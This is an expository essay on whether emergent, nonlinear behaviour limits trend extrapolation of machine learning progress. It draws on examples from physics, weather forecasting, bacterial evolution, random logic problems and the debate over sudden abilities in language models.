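# Whether nonlinear emergent behaviour limits linear extrapolation of machine learning progress

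## What is being extrapolated, and what counts as emergent?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The field produces many measurements, such as error rates, test scores and the amount of computing used for each system. Many forecasts of its progress are trend extrapolations, in which the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to predict future values. This method is sensible because it needs no theory of why the measurements change, and anyone can check the forecast later.

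One objection to it comes from the study of complex systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to work out from the parts alone. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt gave a version of the objection in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He uses the word emergence for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale, and he expects machine learning systems to show them. Spelled out in steps, the objection goes like this:

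1. Trained neural networks are complex systems.
2. Complex systems have emergent properties, which belong to the whole, are missing from the parts and arise from the parts' interaction. For language models the open question is whether they really gain abilities suddenly, or whether the scoring makes it look that way.
3. Emergent properties do not show in trends measured before they appear. This depends on whether nonlinear systems outside machine learning are unpredictable, on whether smooth overall progress can hide sudden gains, and on how much small models reveal about a larger one.
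4. So forecasts that continue those trends are unreliable. Here there is a record to consult, in seventy years of machine translation and in published AI forecasts whose dates have passed. If the forecasts do err, it also matters whether emergence makes progress faster or slower than the trend.

Both sides of the debate agree that neural networks are complex systems. In *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, Steinhardt groups them with financial markets, pathogens, ecosystems, human brains and the Earth's climate. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object strongly to how machine learning researchers talk about emergence, but they also count language models among the complex systems that adapt or learn, along with organisms, brains and economies.

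The case for emergent properties in networks rests partly on analogy. Steinhardt's main evidence was four historical examples from machine learning, but he concedes in an appendix that this is a sketchy basis and that a reader might suspect cherry-picking. So he looked at other sciences and found emergence very common, especially in biology, which he regards as the closest relative of machine learning. He therefore made emergence his default expectation. That seems fair, but it only supports expecting new properties. The conclusion that emergence limits extrapolation also depends on whether anyone could have predicted those properties from earlier measurements. Much of the difficulty comes from the words "linear" and "emergent", which people use in several senses without always noticing.

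### What the measurements are

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Nonlinear means that the output does not change in proportion to the input. Without this function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The weights and a few similar values are the network's parameters. Training starts with random parameter values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning’s Diminishing Returns* gives the example of a network with 480 million parameters trained on only 1.2 million labelled images. In school algebra, that would be far too few equations for so many unknowns.

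A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss is the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Most people care less about loss than about whether the model can add, translate or answer questions about history. Researchers call these downstream tasks and test models on them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, usually with known answers. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score, and the choice of metric can change the score a good deal. If a model says that 347 plus 285 is 631 instead of 632, it scores zero under a metric that accepts only exact answers, but two out of three under one that counts correct digits.

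The attraction of loss for a forecaster is that it tends to fall in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Its general form is

loss = floor + constant / size^power

or, in symbols, L(N) = E + A/N^α. N is the size, E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and A and α are numbers that researchers find by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. "Size" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the training compute, and these do not always move together. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that the model Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the model Gopher but used a similar amount of training compute.

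In an invented example where the floor is 2, the constant is 10 and the power is one half, a model of size 100 has a loss of 3, a model of size 400 has a loss of 2.5, and a model of size 1,600 has a loss of 2.25. Each fourfold increase in size halves the remaining distance to the floor, so the gains shrink but follow the same rule throughout.

A scaling law of this kind predicts a model's loss from its size. Predicting when a model will reach that loss also requires a forecast of when someone will build a model that large, which depends on money and chips as much as on machine learning. Reliable scaling laws therefore don't by themselves make forecasts for 2030 reliable.

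### Three things called linear

In its simplest sense, "linear" means a straight line over time on ordinary axes, where the quantity gains the same amount every year. If a quantity instead doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8), the best-fitting straight line for these four points rises by 2.3 a year. The line predicts 9.5 for the following year, when the true value is 16, and about 23 for ten years after the start, when the true value is 1,024.

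On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the same four points lie exactly on a straight line, because their values counted in doublings are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Extending the line to the tenth year gives ten doublings, or 1,024, which is correct. "Linear" can therefore also mean straight after a change of scale, and growth that is nonlinear in the first sense may still be predictable because it is linear in the second.

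Extrapolating on a logarithmic axis can still go wrong. A fifth point may not fall on the line through the first four, and the axis makes errors look smaller. If the quantity doubled 0.9 times a year instead of once, the actual and forecast lines would be close together for the first few years, but after ten years the quantity would be 512, half of what the forecaster expected.

Linear extrapolation also requires the right scale. Subtracting the floor from the loss gives log(L − E) = log A − α log N, which is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The line curves if the floor is not subtracted. In the invented example, a forecaster who forgot the floor and drew a straight line on logarithmic axes through the losses of 3 and 2.5 would predict 2.08 for a model of size 1,600 and 1.74 for one of size 6,400, which is impossible because the floor is 2.

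"Linear" can also mean additive, a sense unrelated to the axes of a graph. Additive reasoning predicts a whole by summing the separate effects of its parts, as if they did not interact. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025) lists volume, mass, charge and number of atoms as properties for which this works, though McKenzie notes in a footnote that even mass is not strictly additive, because the energy that binds particles together changes the total. Additive reasoning fails for the shine of gold, because a single gold atom is not shiny. Researchers who study complex systems often call a system nonlinear to mean that its parts interact and adding up their separate effects does not predict the whole. McKenzie cites the complexity theorist John Holland, who used the word this way.

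I think the objection is intuitively appealing mostly because it is easy to treat "the sum of the parts fails" as if it implied "the trend will fail".

Whether the parts of a system interact is a poor guide to how easily the whole can be described or predicted. The molecules of a liquid interact strongly, yet McKenzie notes that its density, its temperature and one equation relating such quantities completely describe its equilibrium state. The weight of the goods in a warehouse is exactly the sum of the weights of the boxes, but knowing this isn't enough to predict the total next March.

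### Three definitions of emergence

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) argued against the idea that only people who study fundamental laws do fundamental science. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys those laws, but denied that a scientist could start from them and reconstruct the universe, a claim he called the constructionist hypothesis. He wrote that the behaviour of large aggregates does not follow from "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". At each level of complexity, new properties appear that need their own research.

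Extrapolation in that sentence means reasoning from the parts to the whole, which is close to additive reasoning and has little to do with continuing a curve. Yet one of Anderson's examples does contain a trend. The ammonia molecule is a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, and it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody observes it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts, so physicists must drop the symmetry between left and right when they describe it. The sugar differs qualitatively from ammonia, but a chemist who had timed the first two molecules could have guessed that the others would invert more slowly.

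Anderson does allow that emergent behaviour can be surprising. Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, went unexplained for 30 years after physicists had every fundamental law they needed. He also writes that a crystal displays its symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably", but adds that mid-19th-century scientists could deduce the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning.

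McKenzie, working in the same tradition, defines emergence by novelty alone, so a property is emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts do not. He lists unpredictability among other characteristics that nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient. He also finds that writers on emergence mean different things by prediction. Logical prediction means calculating the property from the parts and their interactions. Historical prediction means that theorists foresaw a phenomenon before experimenters found it. They mostly did not foresee new states of matter, with a few exceptions such as topological insulators. Dynamical prediction concerns chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow large. Machine learning forecasters attempt a fourth kind of prediction, in which they predict the whole from measurements of earlier or smaller versions of it.

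Novelty and suddenness can also occur without each other. Water's density jumps when it boils, but McKenzie does not consider liquid and gas qualitatively different, because some path of pressures and temperatures leads from one to the other without a jump. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more exact definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the external conditions and the rule that the system's parts follow from one moment to the next, "but only by simulation", that is, by running the rule step by step. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole would have causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts. Bedau finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and of no evident use to science.

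His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Somebody who had watched only the first 150 steps would have seen steady if irregular growth and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it would never stop, so the example does support pessimism about extrapolating trends.

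The same game also offers an example that favours the optimist. Some patterns release a "glider", a group of five cells that travels across the grid. In general, nobody can tell from a starting pattern whether it will soon release one, but an observer can run many random patterns, count how often it happens, and estimate the probability for random patterns as a whole. Bedau stresses that observation is generally the only way to discover such laws. He also holds that weakly emergent states are predictable in principle, since a simulation predicts them. His definition excludes any shortcut from the rules to these states, but it leaves open whether past observations are a guide, and in his own examples they sometimes are. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the lack of a shortcut is not enough for emergence. The large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that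 a description much shorter than a full list of the details captures them.

Research on language models changed the meaning of "emergence" by making unpredictability from smaller scales part of the definition, which it is not for Anderson or Bedau. Wei and colleagues start from a broad definition, adapted from Steinhardt and traced back to Anderson, in which emergence is when quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. They then narrow it to abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability by simply extrapolating the smaller models' performance. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays flat at the level of random guessing, then rises clearly past some threshold. Anyone who extended the flat stretch in a straight line would predict more guessing. Wei and colleagues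 compare this pattern to a phase transition, a sharp change in a system's behaviour when some quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes.

Even so, an ability that meets this definition is only unpredictable by one method from one kind of data. The definition leaves open whether another metric, or the loss, would have helped predict it, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the choice of metric may partly explain emergence. They also don't treat the threshold for an ability as fixed, since better training data may lower it.

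Because the meaning of "emergent" has changed, the four-step objection must use one meaning throughout, and either one leaves something to prove. If "emergent" means what Anderson or Bedau meant, it is easy to grant that trained networks have emergent properties, but there is no reason yet to think that earlier trends must fail to predict them. If it means what Wei and colleagues meant, emergent abilities are by definition not predictable from earlier scores, but someone still has to show, ability by ability, that language models have any.

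CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy institute at Georgetown University, distinguishes emergence in the complex-systems sense from the related sense used for language models. Deep learning inherently involves the first, because a network's internal properties are hard to predict from its millions or billions of individual parameters. Other writers do not separate the two. Berti and colleagues, in a 2025 survey also titled *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, apply Anderson's attack on constructionism directly to language models. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), take him to mean that new properties may defy prediction even from a precise understanding of a system's microscopic details. The essay gives that reading some support, since Anderson expects synthesis from the parts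 to be "all but impossible". But predicting a system's properties from its microscopic details is different from extrapolating a graph of earlier scores.

For Krakauer and colleagues, the minimum sign of emergence is a shorter description of a system, in terms of a few large-scale quantities, that still predicts what it will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes a liquid by bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without following individual molecules, and engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics for a similar reason. On this view, emergence doesn't require an abrupt change, and it often makes prediction practical. A formula that gives a network's loss from its size, without describing what individual parameters do, looks like the kind of description that emergence permits. However, Krakauer and colleagues would not apply the word to a language model because of a good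 fit alone. They also want evidence that new, simplified representations have formed inside the network and that its performance depends on them.

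## Are nonlinear systems unpredictable?

The claim that emergent properties do not follow earlier trends seems plausible largely because of a broader belief that nonlinear systems are unpredictable. Engineers have practical reasons to think so. *Emergent Engineering* (Krakauer, 2019) lists five axioms of classical engineering, one of which is to keep a system in its linear range, where its collective behaviour is predictable and controllable. Most evolved complex systems, such as immune systems and economies, operate outside that range and often close to tipping points. Krakauer thinks this is why societies that reached the moon have done so poorly at curing cancer or stabilising their economies.

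One of his examples is Eroom's law, the observation that drug discovery has become slower and more expensive since the 1980s. The name reverses the "Moore" in Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years. Eroom's law is good evidence that ordinary engineering fails to control a complex system, but weak evidence that nobody can forecast one, because anyone could have extended the trend of rising costs. Predictability depends on the quantity being forecast and the measurements available, and it varies a lot across five well-studied nonlinear systems.

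### Haemoglobin

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, is one of Steinhardt's biological examples of emergence. It transports oxygen efficiently because of a nonlinear curve that small molecules could not produce. Each haemoglobin molecule has four binding sites, and once oxygen occupies one of them the others bind it more readily. The physiologist Archibald Hill gave an equation for the result in 1910:

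Y = p^n / (P50^n + p^n)

Y is the share of sites that hold oxygen, p is the oxygen pressure, P50 is the pressure at which half the sites are full, and n measures how strongly the sites cooperate. For human blood, P50 is about 26 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and n is about 2.7. At 10 mmHg, (10/26)^2.7 is 0.076, so Y is 0.076/1.076, or 7%. A straight line on ordinary axes through the origin and this point gives 28% at 40 mmHg, roughly the pressure in the veins of a resting person, while the equation gives 76%. At 150 mmHg the line exceeds 100%, which is impossible.

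Two measurements give a much better prediction on another scale. Hill's equation implies that the ratio of full to empty sites, Y/(1 − Y), equals (p/P50)^n. Plotted against pressure with both axes logarithmic, this ratio is a straight line of slope n. It is 0.076 at 10 mmHg and 0.49 at 20 mmHg, or 6.5 times as large. Doubling the pressure again should multiply the ratio by another 6.5, giving 3.2 full sites for every empty one at 40 mmHg. That means 76% of sites are full, which is correct. Real blood departs somewhat from Hill's equation when it is almost empty or almost full of oxygen, and the curve shifts with acidity and temperature. But physiologists have measured those shifts too, and doctors rely on the curve every day.

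Studying one binding site alone would not have revealed the curve. Myoglobin, a related protein in muscle, has a single site, so its n is 1. If four independent sites had the same P50 as haemoglobin, a drop in pressure from 100 to 20 mmHg would release 36% of the oxygen they could hold, whereas haemoglobin releases 64%. Adding up the behaviour of single sites therefore fails for haemoglobin, although extrapolating the trend works well on the right axes.

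### Weather

The weather is the standard example of an unpredictable nonlinear system. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) reduced the equations for a fluid heated from below to three variables and computed how they changed over time. The solution never settled into a repeating pattern, and two almost identical starting states could later become very different.

To explain why, Lorenz used an even simpler system, a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. If the current number is below one half, the next is twice as large. If it is above one half, the next is 2 minus twice the number. If two sequences start a tiny distance ε apart, the gap doubles at each step while it remains small, reaching 2^k·ε after k steps. An initial error of 0.001 grows to about half the range in nine steps, by which time the forecast is useless. Halving the initial error delays this by only one step.

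In general, if errors double every τ days and a forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, its range is

T = τ · log₂(Δ/ε)

Halving the initial error ε extends the forecast by one doubling time, τ days, however small ε already was. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only about ten doubling times. To keep extending the forecast by the same number of days, the initial error must shrink exponentially.

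*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) puts the error-doubling time at about 1.5 to 2.3 days for AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on records of past weather. At that rate, cutting the initial error to a tenth should extend forecasts by 5 to 7.6 days. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried this with physics-based models and gained up to 5 days, on top of the roughly 10 days that forecasters could already manage. In one test, they started forecasts from states that differed by a tenth of the usual uncertainty. After 15 days, the forecasts were no more alike than random samples of weather for that date. One showed slightly mild weather in northern Europe, where a cold surge had arrived.

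The formula is too optimistic for the atmosphere, because errors in small whirls double faster than errors in large storms. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains the consequence with an argument that Lorenz published in 1969. Suppose that a model gives useful forecasts for 7 days, and that the size of its grid boxes is then halved repeatedly. If errors double twice as fast at each smaller scale, the first halving adds 3.5 days and the second adds 1.75. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), which never exceeds 14 days however fine the grid becomes.

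Simulations fit this picture. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* finds that perfect knowledge of the initial state would extend forecasts by 4 to 5 days, and that cutting the uncertainty by 90% would achieve nearly all of that gain. The exact limit is still disputed, and *The real butterfly effect* (2014) notes that mathematicians have not settled whether the basic equations of fluid motion contain such a limit.

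The two-week limit on weather prediction is itself an extrapolation. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that errors doubled every five days in an early model. They challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model, by repeatedly adjusting its starting state until its output matched the weather that had actually followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86%, and in a subset run with more precise arithmetic, some skill lasted about 33 days. Forecasters can't make this adjustment in advance, because it requires knowing the later weather. The same starting states improved another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, so part of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. The experiment still suggests that there are better starting states than the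 ones forecasters now use.

Averages are far easier to predict than daily weather. Lorenz remarked that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even when its details are not. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in Chicago on 14 July next year can still say that July will be warmer than January. Lorenz also found a regularity in his three-variable system. When he plotted each peak of one variable against the next peak, the points fell on a thin curve, so someone who didn't know the equations could have predicted the next peak from the last one. Using the curve repeatedly to predict later peaks would still have magnified any error in the first.

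AI weather models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and one estimate put the necessary record at about 10^30 years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the models' accuracy to what their training data leave out. In a test system where 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, networks trained on every variable at the finest time step forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at coarse time steps. The networks trained on less data had learned how the fast variables affect the slow ones, but their errors did not grow as fast.

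A similar pattern appears in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with different time steps. The network with 24-hour steps gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one with one-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days. The networks with longer steps are more accurate, but their physics is less realistic, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that such models also struggle with unprecedented extremes. The average scores are therefore less reassuring for anyone trying to forecast a record-breaking storm.

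### Evolving bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. His laboratory grew them in flasks with a small daily ration of glucose and regularly froze samples. Researchers can revive a frozen ancestor, let it compete with its descendants, and measure the descendants' relative fitness, which is the ratio of their growth rate to the ancestor's.

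Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves for fitness over 50,000 generations. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum. The other was a power law,

w = (bt + 1)^a

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are fitted constants. With values close to those that suit the experiment, a = 0.095 and b = 0.005, fitness is about 1.45 after 10,000 generations and 1.69 after 50,000. A straight line on ordinary axes through the values at the start and at 10,000 generations would give almost 3.3.

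They also back-tested both curves by fitting them to the first 20,000 generations and comparing their predictions with data from the remaining 30,000. The power law predicted the later data well, while the hyperbola came out too low. Both curves had looked reasonable on the early data, so a forecaster could not have chosen between them by how well they fit the past. The power law also had theoretical support, because the researchers derived it from two known features of such populations: beneficial mutations compete with one another, and each one helps less in a bacterium that is already fitter.

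None of this predicted the experiment's most famous event, in which one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate after more than 30,000 generations and grew much larger. The flasks contain citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it as food when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, revived frozen bacteria from different points in that population's history to see whether the trait would evolve again. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. Some mutation had apparently made the trait reachable by about generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone saw it.

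The preparation was under way for a long time, but a graph of average fitness would not have shown it. Better measurements might have helped, since the researchers did detect the change in potential through the replays, although only after they knew which trait to look for. Eleven other populations in the same conditions had not evolved the trait by then, so even a perfect fitness forecast would have been almost no help in predicting when it would evolve.

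Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* goes further, arguing that we can't list the possible outcomes of evolution and give each a probability, as we can for a coin toss, because organisms keep finding new uses for old parts. Some early fish, for example, had lungs that happened to affect their buoyancy, and those lungs later evolved into swim bladders. Biologists can explain this in retrospect, but the article holds that nobody could list in advance all the uses an organ might acquire.

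The argument applies only partly to citrate. The possibility of feeding on citrate was easy to name, since citrate was in every flask, but it was hard to predict when this would happen or how likely it was. Forecasters of machine learning face both problems. They can name many abilities they are waiting for and test for them regularly, but other abilities may be as hard to think of beforehand as the swim bladder was.

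### Random logic problems

A system can change abruptly at a point that researchers know precisely. In a 3-SAT problem, each variable is either true or false, and each clause joins three of them, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution is a choice of values that satisfies every clause. Almost all large, randomly generated problems have a solution if they have fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost none do above that ratio.

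Anyone who had tested only ratios of 1, 2 and 3 would have found solutions nearly every time and, by extending that flat line, would have been badly wrong at 5. A simple calculation would have warned them. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments of values, and each random clause rules out one eighth of them. After m clauses the expected number of solutions is therefore

2^n · (7/8)^m

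which falls below 1 when m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Beyond that ratio, large problems almost never have solutions. The true threshold is lower because a few problems with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average high after most problems have none. Methods that physicists developed for disordered magnets give about 4.267, and computer experiments agree, although mathematicians have not proved that exact value.

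Researchers can also estimate where the sharp change will happen in large problems by solving only small ones. With a few dozen variables, the share of solvable problems declines gradually as clauses are added. The decline becomes steeper as the number of variables grows, and the curves for different sizes cross close to the threshold. The method works because researchers already know that the ratio of clauses to variables is the quantity to vary, and can generate problems on both sides of the threshold. A forecaster who has no theory and only data from one side would find such a change much harder to predict.

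Knowing the threshold also doesn't help much with a particular problem near it. No known method quickly settles every such problem, and these problems tend to need the longest searches.

### Cellular automata and computational irreducibility

Bedau defined weak emergence by the need to simulate a system step by step. Stephen Wolfram had named a similar idea, computational irreducibility, in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome with substantially less work than running the process itself. Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. The simplest are single rows of black and white cells.

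Some of these rules have shortcuts. Under Wolfram's rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black on the previous step. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern follows Pascal's triangle, with black cells where the numbers are odd, so a mathematician can work out a cell in the millionth row without computing the rows before it. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not both. This is hardly more complicated than rule 90, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the column of cells directly below the starting cell. Still, close to half of the cells computed so far in that column are black.

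Irreducibility is a claim about exact outcomes, and an irreducible system may still follow simple laws on a larger scale. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) grouped neighbouring cells of cellular automata into blocks and, for many of the automata, found simpler rules that described only the blocks. One of these automata can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general shortcut exists for predicting its details. The simpler rule discards those details, much as the coarse weather networks discard fine detail.

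Neural network training resembles these systems because it repeatedly applies the same procedure to its own output. Sohl-Dickstein varied the settings that engineers choose before training and mapped which combinations made training succeed or fail. The boundary between them was a fractal, with intricate structure at every magnification. Near that boundary, a successful run doesn't reliably predict what will happen after a tiny change in the settings. But there can still be large regions on either side where training reliably succeeds or reliably fails, and engineers can choose settings within the region where it succeeds. Likewise, even if nobody can find a network's final weights without training it, its average error may still be predictable. Irreducibility alone therefore doesn't show that a trend in average error or test scores will break.

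### Is biology the right comparison for machine learning?

In his 2022 essay series "More Is Different for AI", Steinhardt contrasts an Engineering worldview, which relies on measured trends, with a Philosophy worldview, which gives more weight to thought experiments and conceptual arguments. In one of the essays, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he calls pure trend extrapolation self-defeating, because one trend is that breaks in trends are becoming more common. He dates his four breaks to about 1995, when cheap storage made learning from data practical; about 2015, when computers became fast enough for deep networks; 2020, when language models learned tasks from a few examples; and 2021, when researchers reported networks that generalised abruptly late in training.

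The intervals between breaks shrink from twenty years to five to one, but the breaks of 1995 and 2015 were gradual changes in how a whole field worked, while the later two were specific experimental findings. A list compiled in 2022 would also tend to include more minor events from recent years. Steinhardt grants this, but he expects a more careful list to support him and offered to bet on further breaks. He still wants forecasters to use data. In reply to a reader, he guessed that machine learning researchers rely on empirical evidence for 95% of a prediction and argued for closer to half.

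Steinhardt finds biology a useful comparison because evolution and training are both optimisation processes. Both make many small changes that improve some measure of success, and both combine simple, well-understood parts into wholes that are hard to understand. Machine learning has also benefited from cheaper computing, as biology has from cheaper DNA sequencing. He does not base the comparison on the similarity between artificial and biological neurons, which he thinks people exaggerate.

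He also draws a more optimistic claim from the same comparison, that empirical findings often generalise very far even after emergent changes. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a network give wrong answers. Networks had changed greatly by 2022, yet as far as he knew all of them still had this weakness, and the best partial remedy was the same for all of them. His main example from biology is the phage group, researchers who studied viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest organisms available. Their work helped to found molecular biology, although some colleagues had doubted that anything so simple could be informative. Many discoveries about single-celled bacteria turned out to hold for humans, who have about 30 trillion cells.

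Steinhardt has some sympathy for the objection that all life shares a common ancestry, which neural networks lack. He replies that ancestry did not guarantee that findings would carry over from bacteria to humans, since the two differ even in how their genes regulate one another. A reader raised a harder problem, which is that the phage group already knew a good deal about humans and so knew roughly what to look for. Aliens who had studied only *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. People who forecast future AI systems are closer to the aliens' position. Most of the findings that did generalise, such as "networks remain easy to fool", also give little indication of when a new ability will arrive.

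Findings in economics from one place or period often fail in another, so findings in machine learning might too. Steinhardt suspects that the two fields differ because economists can seldom run controlled experiments. Machine learning researchers can change one setting, train the network again and compare the results, far more easily than a biologist could. He proposed that if the science of machine learning finds important, robust regularities within five years, and they survive repeated phase transitions, that would be evidence that findings in the field can generalise. He was optimistic. The five years end around the beginning of 2027. Scaling laws are an obvious candidate for such a regularity, but he did not define "important" or say how many transitions would be enough, so fair judges could disagree about the result.

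The biggest difference between trained and evolved systems is that trained systems are easier to experiment on, which mostly helps the forecaster. Lenski's populations needed more than twenty years to reach 50,000 generations. A laboratory can train hundreds of small networks in far less time and record every weight. Another difference is that the parts of an economy or an ecosystem are adaptive agents, while the units of a network are not. In *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, Steinhardt calls this only a partial disanalogy, because groups of units might come to behave like agents and because people respond to the systems they use. A reader objected that most of the essay's examples show a single failed attempt at control, whereas people can learn from repeated attempts. This objection is stronger for networks than for economies, since a failed training run on a small network costs little.

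Developers can't train the largest models hundreds of times to see what varies, so the experiments they can repeat cheaply involve smaller systems than the ones people most want to forecast. A forecast for a particular year also depends on money and chips, and nobody can rerun the industry's development with one factor changed. Lenski's fitness curve is a reasonable comparison for predicting the average error of a network of a given size, but economics seems at least as close a comparison as biology for predicting what AI systems will be able to do in 2030.

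## Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

Much of the case for sudden gains in machine learning rests on graphs that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022. They gathered published scores for several families of language models and plotted each score against training compute. A family is a series of models that one developer built in much the same way at different sizes. The main families were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Much better models have since replaced all of these, but researchers still disagree about what the graphs mean.

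### Scores that left chance level

In most of the tests, the model received a few solved examples and then a new problem, and had to continue the text with an answer. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several factors of ten, and then the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Other abilities appeared at very different scales:

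| Ability | Family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after extra training in writing out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Maths word problems, writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
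| Questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Deciding whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The highest threshold here is about 28,000 times the lowest, so these models had no single size at which they became capable.

Word in Context is the best example of a misleading trend. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than guessing. They suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM was built without that change, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with almost ten times as much compute as the largest GPT-3, scored clearly above chance. Extrapolating from GPT-3's flat results would have given the wrong forecast, and so did the developers' informed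 explanation of those results.

Wei and colleagues' claim that smaller models showed no sign of later abilities is weaker than it sounds, because those models were often much smaller than the ones that had the abilities. The largest GPT-3 model used 14 times as much compute as the next largest. The factor was 43 for Gopher and 66 for Chinchilla. All three families rose above chance on MMLU in these gaps, so the results fit either a sudden jump or a steady climb between the two largest models. GPT-3's arithmetic is harder to explain by gaps between models, because its score jumped between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, only a factor of two in compute.

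In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that a denser series of models might show a smooth rise, but argues that scores below the threshold would still be flat, so extrapolating from them would still give the wrong answer. He contrasts this with the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4, parts of which its developers could predict from models with about a thousandth of the compute.

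Judging suddenness by eye is unreliable, so the creators of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, proposed a measure that they called breakthroughness. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* gives the formula, which in words is

breakthroughness = ± (best score − worst score) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

Breakthroughness is positive if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score. Suppose five models, in order of size, score 1%, 2%, 1%, 3% and 40%. The range is 39 points, and the squared changes are 1, 1, 4 and 1,369, with a median of 2.5. Dividing the range by the square root of that median gives a breakthroughness of about 25. Five models that improve by 10 points at each step have a breakthroughness of only 4. A companion measure, linearity, is high for steady improvement.

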